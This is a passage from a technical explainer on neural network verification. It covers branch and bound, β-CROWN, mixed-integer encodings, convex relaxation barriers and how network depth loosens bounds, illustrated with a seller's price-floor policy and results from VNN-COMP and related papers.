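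The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving each input's interval four times gives 16 boxes for one input, 4,096 for three and more than 10²⁴ for twenty. An image classifier has thousands of inputs, so verifiers usually split its neurons instead. For a bargaining policy with only three inputs (the latest bid, its own last offer and the rounds left), splitting the inputs is usually better.

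Branch and bound is also easier when a network has few inputs. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 64 neurons, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line. Sixty-four lines cut a plane into at most 2,081 pieces, so almost none of the 2⁶⁴ on-off combinations can occur. The 3-SAT policies are harder because they have a separate input for every variable. Among the tools in VNN-COMP 2025, PyRAT splits the inputs of small networks and the neurons of large ones, while CORA splits both at once.

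### Carrying a split into the bound

A neuron split also limits each case to certain inputs. In the example, the first neuron is off only for bids of 0 or less. Ordinary backward substitution cannot use this limit because it takes its worst case over the whole box.

Suppose the verifier splits the first neuron and keeps the second neuron's input range from the unsplit problem. In the off case, h₁ is 0 and the upper line for h₂ gives y ≥ 85 − 15x. The minimum of this bound over [−1, 1] is 70, at x = 1, but the off case excludes that bid.

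Shiqi Wang and colleagues introduced β-CROWN in 2021 to solve this problem, and it is the source of the β in α,β-CROWN. It uses a Lagrange multiplier, a number β ≥ 0 that puts a price on breaking a constraint. Since x ≤ 0 in the off case, βx is never positive, and adding it to a lower bound leaves a valid lower bound:

y ≥ 85 − 15x + βx.

At β = 15 the x terms cancel, and the bound rises from 70 to 85. In the on case, the starting bound is 85 + 25x with x ≥ 0, so the verifier subtracts βx instead. At β = 25, the bound is again 85.

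In a deeper network, the constraint usually concerns the input of a hidden neuron. The verifier adds the β term when backward substitution reaches that neuron, then carries it back to the network's inputs along with the other terms. The gradient search that adjusts the slopes can also adjust the β multipliers, since every non-negative β gives a valid bound.

For a single linear constraint over a box, Zhou and colleagues show that a program can find the best β directly. As β grows, the bound rises and then falls in straight segments, which meet where an input's coefficient becomes zero. The program only has to sort those values of β and find the peak. In the off case of the example, the peak is at 15.

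Both cases now have a bound of 85, no better than before the split, because the second neuron's triangle still covers all bids from −1 to 1. In the off case, Clip-and-Verify (Zhou et al.) uses the constraint x ≤ 0 to shrink the box to [−1, 0]. The second neuron's input range then shrinks to [−0.5, 0.5], its upper line drops to 0.5x + 0.5, and the bound becomes 90. In the on case, the second neuron is stable and the bound is also 90.

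The method can also use part of a bound that fails over the whole box, since a linear function that is too low in one part of the box may be high enough in another. With slope 0, the example's lower bound is 85 − 15x, which is at least 88 for every bid up to −0.2. With slope 1, it is 85 + 25x, which is at least 88 from 0.12 upwards. That leaves only the bids between −0.2 and 0.12, where the second neuron is always on. The relaxation gives a lower bound of 90 there, which proves the claim without any split. The slope that gave the best overall bound, 0.375, would not help here because its bound is 85 everywhere.

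Zhou and colleagues found that their full method reduced the number of sub-problems but did not always reduce the total time. On six-input problems about the stability of a flight controller, it cut the number of sub-problems from 142 million to 5.3 million, but total time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds. On networks used in computer systems, it halved the number of sub-problems, but total time rose from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. A simpler variant that only shrinks the input box took about 1,170 seconds on the same networks.

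A proof can take a long time even when the network has few inputs. For another flight controller, the property had to hold over a large range of physical states, and α,β-CROWN without clipping had not finished after three days. The full method, with clipping, took about 22 hours and 1.1 billion sub-problems.

### Whole-number variables and a tolerance

A designer can also leave the splitting to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input p and output h, Dutta and colleagues add a variable t that can only be 0 or 1, with four constraints:

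h ≥ p, h ≤ p + Mt, h ≥ 0, h ≤ M(1 − t).

M must be at least the largest absolute value p can take. If t is 0, the first two constraints force h to equal p, and the third allows this only when p is not negative. If t is 1, the last two force h to be 0, and the first allows this only when p is not positive. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. The solver runs its own branch and bound. It lets t take fractional values to get a bound, then tries t = 0 and t = 1 separately, which amounts to splitting the neuron.

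An M much larger than necessary makes the first bounds very loose. Sälzer and Lange describe a version with separate constants for the positive and negative sides. If these match the neuron's actual input range [l, u], allowing fractional t gives exactly the triangle relaxation, and the example starts from a bound of 85, compared with −905 when M is 100 for both neurons. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also uses a mixed-integer encoding, with input ranges from α-CROWN.

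Dutta and colleagues built this encoding into a program called Sherlock. It solves what they call the range estimation problem: for a bounded input region described by linear constraints, bound both ends of the output range to within a tolerance δ > 0. They describe the search for the maximum, and the search for a price floor is its mirror image:

1. Pick any input in the region and compute the offer.
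2. Descend locally. The inputs that switch on the same neurons as the current input form a region in which the price is a linear function, so a linear program can find the lowest offer there. Repeat from the new input until the offer stops falling in any useful amount.
3. Call the lowest offer so far B, and ask the mixed-integer solver whether any input gives an offer of B − δ or less.
4. If there is one, return to step 2 from that input. If there is none, B − δ is a certified lower bound.

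The search must end. The price is a continuous function on a closed and bounded region, so it has a minimum m. Each new input the solver finds lowers B by at least δ, and B can never fall below m, so if the first offer was y₀, the solver can find at most (y₀ − m)/δ new inputs. When it finds none, B − δ < m ≤ B.

In the example with δ = 1, suppose the search starts at a bid of −1. The offer is flat at 100 there, so local descent makes no progress. The solver then searches for an offer of 99 or less and might return a bid of 0.3, where the offer is 96. Descent from there reaches a bid of 0, where the offer is 90. The solver finds no offer of 89 or less, so 89 is a certified lower bound and the workshop's claim holds. With δ = 3, the bound would be 87, which is too low for the threshold of 88. A seller who cares about only one threshold can skip the descent and run the solver once to check whether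 any offer falls below it.

In 2017, Dutta and colleagues tested this approach with Sherlock on 100 random networks for each of several designs, setting δ to 0.001 and allowing 20 minutes per network. They compared Sherlock with Reluplex, a solver by Katz and colleagues that extends a standard algorithm for linear programs to handle ReLUs and splits a neuron only when it has to.

| Inputs | Hidden layers × neurons | Share of non-zero weights | Solved by Sherlock | Solved by Reluplex |
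|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 10 | 50% | 99 | 86 |
| 10 | 5 × 10 | 50% | 91 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 × 10 | 20% | 100 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 × 10 | 50% | 64 | 12 |
| 5 | 8 × 10 | 95% | 40 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 × 50 | 5% | 99 | 32 |
| 10 | 5 × 50 | 20% | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 × 50 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

More layers and denser connections made the networks harder to solve. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Reluplex, which answers yes-or-no questions and so had to narrow down each range through repeated queries. Many of its runs also ended in a software error before time ran out.

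Random networks were harder for Sherlock to analyze than trained ones. It solved none of the random networks with 250 neurons and half their weights non-zero, but it found the range of a trained network with two inputs and 1,500 neurons in under ten minutes. For the three-input controller described earlier, it returned the range [−2.68772, 3.00263], so, given the tolerance, the lowest command is between −2.68772 and −2.68672. A price policy with few inputs resembles these trained networks more than the random ones.

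### What current verifiers can solve

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. VNN-COMP 2025 reused these networks with 186 claims and a limit of 116 seconds per claim, and α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum settled all 186. The freight policy of de Avila-Armenta and colleagues has only 128 ReLUs, so its size should not be an obstacle, although a narrow margin or a wide input region could still make a proof slow.

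Seven tools competed in the 2025 edition. The main ranking covered 16 sets of problems, and the best tool on each set received 100 points, for a maximum of 1,600.

| Tool | Score | Problems solved | Reported as proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 1,493 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 1,382 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 1,074 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 926 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 747 |
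| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 810 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 1,122 |

SobolBox samples inputs and reports a claim as true when it finds no violation. Its developer describes this method as high-confidence but unsound, so the tool's last figure does not count proofs in the usual sense. According to VNN-COMP 2025, the best tools are converging on linear bound propagation on GPUs combined with branch and bound. The next competition will follow broadly similar procedures, and its results are scheduled for presentation in Lisbon on 24–25 July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

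Two of the 2025 problem sets resemble a price floor more closely than the image classifiers do. In one, each network has one output and two inputs that range over [−2, 2], and each claim is about how the output compares with a threshold. Four tools that compute real bounds (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA) settled all 32 claims, 15 of which were true. In the other set, each claim is that a safety property holds over the entire state space of a controller with two to six inputs. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 of these claims, while PyRAT refuted all six false ones but proved only two of the six true ones.

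Much recent work concerns which neuron to split. In the example, splitting the second neuron finishes the proof at once, while splitting the first gains nothing if the hidden ranges stay fixed. Davis and colleagues choose by lookahead. Their verifier simulates splits on a shortlist of neurons, follows each with a further simulated split, and then commits to one. One of their scoring rules is ab/(a + b + 1), where a and b are the numbers of other neurons that become stable in each of the two cases. A split that stabilizes five neurons in each case scores about 2.3, while one that stabilizes nine in one case and one in the other scores about 0.8. The rule favors balanced splits because the harder case tends to determine the total time. The verifier uses lookahead only for the first few splits, which affect everything below them.

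The gains from lookahead depend heavily on the tool and the problem. With the verifier Marabou, lookahead raised the number of solved problems in one set of 235 from 30 to 47. In the other comparisons with Marabou, the change ranged from three fewer solved problems to 12 more. The standard rule in α,β-CROWN already simulates one split, and deeper lookahead added at most one solved problem per set, though it solved the problems that needed branch and bound 15% to 24% faster on average. The simulations also take time. Solving time rose from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds on one easy problem but fell from 538 to 66 seconds on a hard one.

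Simulated splits can also reveal facts that hold throughout the search. In the example, the first neuron is on only for positive bids, and the second is on for all bids above −0.5. The second is therefore on whenever the first is, so a verifier can discard the combination "first on, second off" without computing a bound. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, collect such implications between pairs of neurons and pass them to a solver for logical formulas, which checks each new combination of splits with very little computation. With this addition, Marabou and α,β-CROWN proved up to 34% more claims.

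## False alarms from loose bounds

An attempt to prove a price floor ends in a proof, a refutation or an undecided result. The result is undecided when the certified lower bound L is below the threshold t but no offer below t has been found. If m is the true minimum, the proof condition L ≥ t is equivalent to the rule stated earlier, that the gap, m − L, must be no larger than the margin, m − t. The gap can't be negative, so no sound method can prove a claim with a negative margin, and an alarm about such a policy is real. An alarm is false when the margin is zero or more but smaller than the gap, so that L < t ≤ m. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) state the mirror-image condition for an upper bound and call the failure a false negative, because they count a proof as the positive result.

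The example seller's true minimum offer is 90. The earlier lower bounds on it were 70 from intervals, 85 from linear relaxation with the best slope, and 90 after one split.

| Threshold t | Margin | Intervals (L = 70) | Optimised relaxation (L = 85) | One split (L = 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 25 | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 80 | 10 | False alarm | Proved | Proved |
| 88 | 2 | False alarm | False alarm | Proved |
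| 92 | −2 | Real alarm | Real alarm | Real alarm |

Intervals are enough to prove a threshold of 65. They fail at 80, as do the slopes that CROWN and DeepPoly choose by rule of thumb. Fast-Lin's bound is exactly 80, which is just enough, and the optimised relaxation gives a bound of 85. Only a split can prove the workshop's reservation value of 88. An alarm at 92 is correct, because the policy offers 90 at x = 0.

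A seller with a larger network doesn't know m, so it can't fill in the margin column. Undecided results at 88 and 92 look the same until someone finds the offer of 90 or raises the bound.

### Policies that bargain close to their threshold

The margin depends on how the seller bargains. If the workshop's buyer will pay at most 89, a policy that never offers below 90 can't make the sale, but one that drops to 88 in the last round can. Training that rewards price minus r favours the second policy, which has no margin. The easiest policy to certify ignores the bids and always offers 110, but it bargains poorly.

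A smaller margin requires a tighter bound, which takes more computation. On the example network, a verifier that repeatedly halves the box and uses interval arithmetic needs three boxes for a margin of 10, six for a margin of 2 and ten for a margin of 0.1. With no margin, it never finishes. The count grows slowly here because the price is near its minimum only around a single bid. A policy with more inputs might offer its lowest price in every state close to the deadline, regardless of past bids. The verifier would then have to cut that whole part of the input region into small boxes.

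### The limit of one triangle per neuron

In 2019, Salman and colleagues measured how many false alarms remain when a verifier gets the best possible bound from one triangle per ReLU. For each hidden neuron, they solved linear programs to find the tightest input range allowed by the triangles in earlier layers. They then used those ranges in the final linear programs. For comparison, they ran a faster approximate method and an exact mixed-integer solver with a one-hour time limit.

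The networks classified handwritten digits. For each test image, each method tried to prove that no change of up to ε per pixel would produce a wrong label, and the table gives the share of images for which it failed. Each row is a different network, trained for the ε shown. All four networks have two hidden layers of 100 neurons, compared with the freight policy's two layers of 64, and they take far more inputs.

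| Training | ε | Fast method | Best triangles | Exact solver | False alarms from best triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On attacked images | 0.03 | 13.40% | 10.04% | 5.78% | At least 4.26% |
| On attacked images | 0.05 | 33.09% | 23.29% | 11.38% | At least 11.91% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 71.34% | 61.59% | 34.37% | At least 27.22% |
| With a relaxation in the training objective | 0.1 | 18.32% | 17.24% | 14.45% | 2.79% |

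The last column is the difference between the two columns before it. An alarm is false if the exact solver proves the image safe and the triangles don't. In the third row, at least 44% of the alarms from the best triangles were false. The true share could be higher, because the exact solver ran out of time on some images. Replacing the fast method with the best triangles lowered the alarm rate by less than ten percentage points. For a given network, a larger ε can only shrink the margin and tends to widen the gap. Both effects probably contribute to the rise from the first row to the third, but those rows also use different networks.

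In a second experiment, on ten images, Salman and colleagues compared the largest change they could prove harmless with the smallest harmful change an attack could find. For digit networks trained without a relaxation, the change the attack found was 1.5 to 5 times larger. They called the limit on what relaxations can prove the convex relaxation barrier. They also proved that applying Lagrange multipliers to the original problem, with its exact ReLUs, doesn't avoid this barrier, because the resulting bound is no better than the one from the triangles. These results apply only to relaxation alone, and verifiers that also split the problem into cases have since done much better.

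*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that the barrier affects even a function as simple as the maximum of two inputs. No finite ReLU network that computes this function gets exact bounds from the triangle relaxation on every box. The usual network for it is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). When both inputs range from 0 to 1, the relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, although the maximum never exceeds 1.

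For a price floor, the corresponding function is the minimum. Suppose a seller always asks the lower of two reference prices p and q, each between 90 and 110. A network can compute this as q − ReLU(q − p). The ReLU's input ranges from −20 to 20, so its upper line is 0.5(q − p) + 10, and substituting gives

price ≥ 0.5(p + q) − 10.

The smallest value of the right side is 80, at p = q = 90. Because 80 is below 88, a threshold of 88 raises a false alarm, even though the seller never asks less than 90. A different network for the minimum might be exact on this box, but by the theorem it would be inexact on some other box.

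The triangle bounds a ReLU using only the weighted sum that enters it, while Tjandraatmadja and colleagues use the separate inputs to that sum. In the reference-price example, p is at least 90, so ReLU(q − p) can't exceed q − 90. This upper limit gives price ≥ q − (q − 90) = 90, which is exact. The best relaxation of this kind can need exponentially many inequalities for one neuron, but a program can find the most useful one in time proportional to the number of inputs. Their fast version proved more claims than the best triangle method on a standard set of image classifiers.

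### A barrier for every convex relaxation

A relaxation can also describe several neurons together. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, asked whether enough of this joint treatment would always give the exact answer, and proved that it would not. Their example has two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and a first layer with two neurons:

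u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5), u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

Later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is 0 only if u₁ and u₂ are both 1, and no input makes them both 1. When both neurons are on, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so the output is at least 1. When either is off, its term is 1, so the output is again at least 1. The true minimum is therefore 1.

The input (−1, −1) gives u = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives u = (0, 2). A convex set contains the line segment between any two of its points, so any convex set that includes these two pairs also includes their midpoint (1, 1), where the output is 0. The constraints in a layerwise relaxation link only neighbouring layers, and those on the later layers have to allow every pair in the first layer's convex set, so they can't exclude (1, 1). Even the best layerwise relaxation therefore returns a lower bound of at most 0.

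If a seller's price were 80 plus 10 times this output, the seller would never ask less than 90, but no layerwise relaxation could prove a floor above 80. Increasing the output weight, here 10, can make this gap arbitrarily large.

Constraints that span several layers don't solve the problem in general. Suppose a relaxation can link any 90% of the layers at once. Mao and colleagues insert layers that pass their values on unchanged, until the two halves of the network are too far apart for any one constraint to connect them. The network's outputs stay the same, and the relaxation still fails. The argument works for any fixed share below 100%. A relaxation of the whole network would be exact, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues point out that finding it is no easier than solving the original problem. Mao and colleagues call their result a universal convex barrier, extend it to the sigmoid and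 tanh, and have formalised the proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language.

By the theorem, every such relaxation fails on some network, but that network may look nothing like a given price policy. The theorem doesn't apply to policies with one hidden layer. Their price is a linear function of the inputs and the ReLU outputs, so its minimum over the smallest convex set containing all achievable combinations of these values occurs at an achievable combination. For the example seller, treating both neurons jointly gives a minimum of exactly 90 without a split. With more layers, there is always an equivalent network that the best layerwise relaxation bounds exactly, but the construction by Mao and colleagues requires already knowing the exact minimum and maximum.

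### Why splitting gets past the barrier

The relaxation includes the unreachable point (1, 1) because it has to cover (2, 0) and (0, 2) with one convex set. Splitting both first-layer neurons puts those pairs into different cases. With both neurons on, the reachable pairs form a triangle with u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1. With only one on, they form a segment along an axis, and with both off they are the single point (0, 0). Each of these sets is convex, so the relaxation doesn't have to add unreachable points. The lowest output is 2 with both neurons off and 1 in each of the other three cases, which proves that the true minimum is 1.

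Mao and colleagues prove that if the input region is divided into convex pieces that stay convex after every layer, the best layerwise relaxation is exact on each piece. Splitting every unstable neuron always produces such pieces, because the network is linear on each one, but it can produce exponentially many. A joint relaxation can often stop splitting earlier. Under the paper's stopping rules, it never needs more pieces than a single-neuron method in the worst case, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer.

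### What tighter relaxations gain in practice

Joint bounds take longer to compute, so using them everywhere can slow a verifier down more than it helps. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, select two or three neurons in one layer, compute joint bounds for those, and use ordinary single-neuron bounds for the rest. In their worked example, the output has to be at least 0. DeepPoly's lower bound of −0.15 causes a false alarm, and the joint bounds raise that lower bound to 0.1.

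They added the method to the first bounding step of the verifier Marabou and tested it on 344 claims about digit classifiers, allowing nearly four hours for each.

| First bounding step | Claims settled | Average time per settled claim |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 202 | 751 seconds |
| Joint bounds for a few neurons | 301 | 619 seconds |
| Joint bounds for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 seconds |

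Each version settled different claims, so the averages cover different sets. On one network, joint bounds for nearly all neurons settled all 36 claims, while the selective version settled only 29, so the extra work can settle more claims when the verifier has time to finish it.

Semidefinite relaxations use products of neuron values. A ReLU splits its input into positive and negative parts, at least one of which is zero, so their product is always zero. This constraint describes the ReLU exactly but isn't linear. The relaxation puts all such products into a matrix and requires it to be positive semidefinite, as every matrix built from actual neuron values is. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, also require every entry to be non-negative. They tested this on 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, about the scale of a very simple price policy.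 Over a box of inputs, the bound matched the exact answer in 95% of cases.

This method isn't yet a practical replacement for splitting. A standard solver for the full relaxation ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. The paper's faster solver can stop at a local minimum, which may lie above the global one, so its result is not a valid lower bound until a second calculation confirms that the minimum is global. That check is a semidefinite program of the same dimension, and the paper leaves making it scale to future work. Slope optimisation needs no such check because every slope it tries gives a valid bound. An exact mixed-integer solver also handled the small test networks and supplied the answers for comparison.

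For larger networks, *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* reports a big reduction in undecided cases. On one image classifier, attacks showed that at most 63.5% of images could be safe. α-CROWN proved 0.5% safe, and β-CROWN, which adds splitting, proved 12.5%. The paper's semidefinite method proved 39.5% alone and 49% with splitting, at up to 150 seconds per image. With splitting, it left 14.5% of images undecided, compared with 51% for β-CROWN. The inputs in these tests ranged over a ball, which limits the total size of a change. Proving a price floor usually requires a box, where every input can reach its extreme at once. The method extends to boxes, but the reported gains are for balls.

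### What a seller can do about an alarm

The quickest response to an alarm is to search for a real violation. A program can start from many random states and adjust each one to lower the price, which takes little more computation than running the policy. If it finds an offer below t, the seller has to change the policy or give up the claim. If it finds none, the alarm may still be real. For the last network in the table from Salman and colleagues, the exact solver showed that permitted changes could make the network misclassify 10.4% of the images, not counting those it already misclassified. The attack, which is a similar search, found such changes for only 9.3%, so it missed about one in ten of the vulnerable images.

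Splitting the problem into more cases can settle whether an alarm is false, but it takes more computing time, and the seller usually can't tell in advance whether the proof will take seconds or days. A proof with many cases also gives the counterpart more to check.

A seller who doesn't want to wait can publish L as a weaker floor. Suppose another seller uses the same network, has a reservation value of 80 and hoped to announce a floor of 88. Linear relaxation has already proved that the network's offers never fall below 85, so the seller can announce 85 without further computation. If the seller later splits the bids at 0.1, the announced floor can rise to 89.1.

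A buyer who sees the weaker floor of 85 can't tell that the policy never asks less than 90, and may hold out for an offer of 86 that will never come. The floor is also too low for the workshop, whose reservation value is 88, because it doesn't rule out an offer of 86, which would leave the workshop 2 worse off than no deal. The workshop could truthfully publish 85, but it would still need a split to know that its own policy is safe.

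An undecided result is not evidence of bad faith. It should make a buyer slightly more doubtful about the policy, since a policy that breaks the threshold can never be proved safe. But an honest seller with a safe policy can get the same result, and this can depend on how the network is written. Baader and colleagues note that ReLU(x) equals x + ReLU(−x). If the lower slope is always 0, the example seller's bound drops from 70 to 60 after this substitution, although every offer stays the same. With a threshold of 65, the original version is proved safe, while the rewritten one raises a false alarm. After an undecided result, the buyer should treat the claimed floor as unproved and rely on L, which holds whatever the seller intended.

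## Why bounds loosen as networks get deeper

The number of layers has a large effect on how often a safe policy raises a false alarm. It is easiest to see why in a network without ReLUs, where every layer only takes weighted sums. Let the first layer have weights W₁ and the second W₂, and let r be the list of input radii (half the width of each input's interval). The output then has

exact radius |W₂W₁|r, interval radius |W₂||W₁|r,

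where the bars remove minus signs, as before. The exact calculation multiplies the matrices first and removes the signs afterwards, while interval arithmetic removes the signs first.

Each entry of W₂W₁ is a sum over the paths from one input to one output, with one term for each hidden neuron. Terms with opposite signs cancel in the exact radius, but interval arithmetic adds their absolute values.

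### A box that grows 32 times

Suppose a network has two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and ten linear layers whose weight matrices all have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), divided by √2. Every two layers return the original inputs, so the true range of each final output is still −1 to 1. Interval propagation, however, computes each radius from the absolute values of the weights, which are all 1/√2. Each layer therefore multiplies the radius by √2, and after ten layers the computed intervals are 32 times too wide.

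Suppose a seller's asking price is 100 plus 10 times the first output. After any even number of these layers, the price's true range is [90, 110], but interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 80 after two layers, 60 after four and −220 after ten.

The first layer turns the square of possible inputs into a diamond with corners at a distance of √2 from the centre. Two intervals can only describe an upright rectangle, and the smallest one that contains the diamond has twice its area. It includes the corner (√2, √2), which no input reaches. The second layer moves that corner to (2, 0), which makes the upper bound on the first output 2. Each further layer adds more corners that no input reaches.

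Linear relaxation gives exact bounds on this network because there is no ReLU to relax, and substituting back to the input multiplies the matrices together before taking a worst case.

According to *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023), interval bounds for two linear layers are exact on every box only if all the paths between any given input and output change that output in the same direction. Suppose the network has ten inputs and ten outputs, and neither the weight matrices nor their product contains a zero. The signs of one row and one column of the product then determine all the others, so a designer could choose only 19 of the 100 signs freely.

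### Tightness with random weights

The ten-layer example has a tightness, the exact width divided by the interval width, of 1/32 or about 0.03. Mao and colleagues calculated what to expect from a network before training, when its weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. For two linear layers with n neurons between them, the average exact width divided by the average interval width is

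τ(n) = √π Γ((n + 1)/2) / (n Γ(n/2)) ≈ √(π/(2n)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. A sum of n terms with random signs typically grows like √n, because most of the terms cancel, while the sum of their sizes grows like n. The ratio therefore shrinks like 1/√n. It is about 0.156 for 64 neurons and 0.056 for 500. Rescaling the weights changes both widths equally and leaves τ as it was.

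With L weight matrices and at least n neurons in every hidden layer, they prove that

tightness ≤ τ(n)^⌊L/2⌋,

where ⌊L/2⌋ is L/2 rounded down. The proof groups the layers in pairs and applies the two-layer result to each pair. Five hidden layers of 64 neurons have six weight matrices, so the tightness is at most 0.156³, or about 0.004, and the intervals are on average more than 250 times too wide.

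The actual decline is faster, because this bound ignores cancellation between successive pairs. With weights of variance 1, each extra layer multiplies the typical size of an input's effect by about √n and the interval radius by about 0.8n. Each hidden layer therefore multiplies the ratio of effect to radius by τ(n). With five hidden layers of 64 units, the ratio is 0.156⁵, so the intervals are more than 10,000 times too wide.

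The depth result is a theorem about linear networks. For ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues prove only a result about width. With one wide hidden layer and random weights, the tightness is about √2 times the linear value, because roughly half the neurons are off and fewer terms cancel. For depth, they rely on an experiment with an untrained image classifier, where tightness fell exponentially with depth, with or without ReLUs. They have since formalised all their proofs in Lean.

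These ReLU results use a local version of tightness, measured on a box around one input, small enough that no neuron switches inside it. For the two-neuron example seller, local tightness is 1/3 at bids above 0, where the price has a slope of 20 but interval arithmetic adds 40 and 20 to get 60. Between −0.5 and 0, only one neuron is on, so local tightness is 1. Over the whole range of bids, tightness is 0.29. On a small digit classifier, local tightness was within about 2% of exact tightness for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. This agreement may not carry over to a price floor, which must hold over a much wider region where many more neurons can switch.

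Ordinary training doesn't restore the lost tightness. A four-layer image classifier trained on attacked images, without interval bounds, had a tightness of 0.001.

### Trained networks with 3 to 13 layers

Training that penalises wide intervals can raise tightness, so adding depth does not always loosen bounds. Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers this way to classify small colour photographs. Tightness fell quickly up to 7 layers and then rose. The share of training images that interval arithmetic could certify peaked at 7 layers and then dropped.

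A deeper network can represent more functions, which should help it fit the training images. But it also starts with looser intervals, and the penalty pushes its weights harder towards making paths agree in direction, which limits what the network can compute. Up to 7 layers, the extra flexibility outweighed this restriction. Beyond that, the penalty still increased tightness, but the network classified fewer images correctly with a certificate. A very deep price policy trained like this could have a bound close to its true minimum and still bargain badly.

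Increasing width had a different effect from increasing depth. As a 7-layer network was widened from half to 16 times its standard width, certified accuracy on the training images kept rising, though by less with each increase, and tightness fell only gradually.

### Keeping the cancellation without a proof

A verifier could try to preserve cancellation by bounding several layers as one block. *Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Deep Neural Network Training* (Alsubaihi, Bibi and colleagues, 2019) treats every hidden neuron that can be on as always on, which makes the block linear. The method then multiplies the block's matrices together before taking absolute values. On deep networks, its bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than interval bounds.

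These bounds hold only on average over random weights, under an assumption about how the outputs vary, and for networks with many inputs, so they can fail for an individual policy. For example, a seller might ask 100 − 10 ReLU(x) − 10 ReLU(−x) for bids x between −1 and 1. If the method treats both neurons as always on, the terms in x cancel and it returns a lower bound of 100, but the seller asks 90 at a bid of 1. Such a method can help train a network, but it can't prove that the network's offers stay above a reservation value.

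### How linear relaxations lose accuracy

Linear relaxation is sound and keeps the cancellation between linear terms, but every unstable ReLU adds error. These errors build up with depth even when the bounds on every hidden unit are exact.

Any number v equals ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v), so two neurons can copy a value from one layer to the next. Suppose a policy copies the bid x through several layers this way. A third neuron in each layer carries the original bid as x + 1, which is never negative and so needs no relaxation. The policy sets its price at 100 plus 10 times the difference between the copy and the original bid. Because the copy is exact, the price is always 100.

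For bids between −1 and 1, the relaxation allows the copy to differ from the bid by up to 0.5 after one layer. The next layer starts from that wrong value and can move it further. The best bounds from one triangle per ReLU are:

| Copying layers | True minimum | Lower bound | Threshold of 88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 95.0 | Proved |
| 2 | 100 | 91.7 | Proved |
| 3 | 100 | 89.2 | Proved |
| 4 | 100 | 86.9 | False alarm |
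| 10 | 100 | 81.5 | False alarm |

Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 80 on the offers at every depth. The relaxation's lower bound starts well above 80 and falls towards it as layers are added, even though those layers don't change any offer.

Splitting the bids at 0 solves the problem because every neuron is then stable in each half, and the bound is 100 for any number of layers. Four copying layers have eight unstable neurons, which could in principle give 256 on-off combinations, but one split is enough because all eight switch at the same bid.

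In most networks the hidden ranges are loose as well. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the first output of the √2 layers from the earlier example and then applies a ReLU. After any even number of layers, its true input range is [2, 4], so it is always on. The interval bounds are [1, 5] after two layers, [−1, 7] after four and [−29, 35] after ten. A verifier that takes its hidden ranges from intervals must therefore treat the neuron as unstable from the fourth layer on. The upper line is then up to 0.9 too high after four layers and up to 15.9 too high after ten.

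The error from unstable neurons in one layer widens the ranges in the next, which can make more neurons there unstable and add more error. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, describes this compounding for networks with one output over a box of inputs, the same form as an offer policy. Depth therefore slows branch and bound because there are more neurons to split and the verifier can discard fewer sub-problems early.

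Tightening also compounds with depth. In *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks*, Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues (2026) trained more than 1,000 networks and found that removing small weights or whole neurons tightened the hidden-layer ranges. The effect grew from layer to layer, and deep, narrow networks gained the most.

### Measured results at five and eight layers

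In *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on digit classifiers of different depths that were not trained to be easy to verify. In the table, "possibly safe" is the share of images for which attacks found no violation, and "undecided" is the share still unresolved after 2,000 seconds per image.

| Hidden layers × neurons | Change allowed per pixel | Possibly safe | Proved in 10 s | Proved in 2,000 s | Undecided |
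|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 100 | 0.026 | 90% | 33% | 40% | 50% |
| 8 × 100 | 0.026 | 86% | 23% | 28% | 58% |
| 5 × 200 | 0.015 | 96% | 46% | 50% | 46% |
| 8 × 200 | 0.015 | 91% | 35% | 37% | 54% |

At each width, the deeper network yielded fewer proofs and more undecided images. Allowing 200 times as much time added 2 to 7 percentage points, as expected if the number of sub-problems grows exponentially. Sherlock's success rate on random networks also fell with depth.

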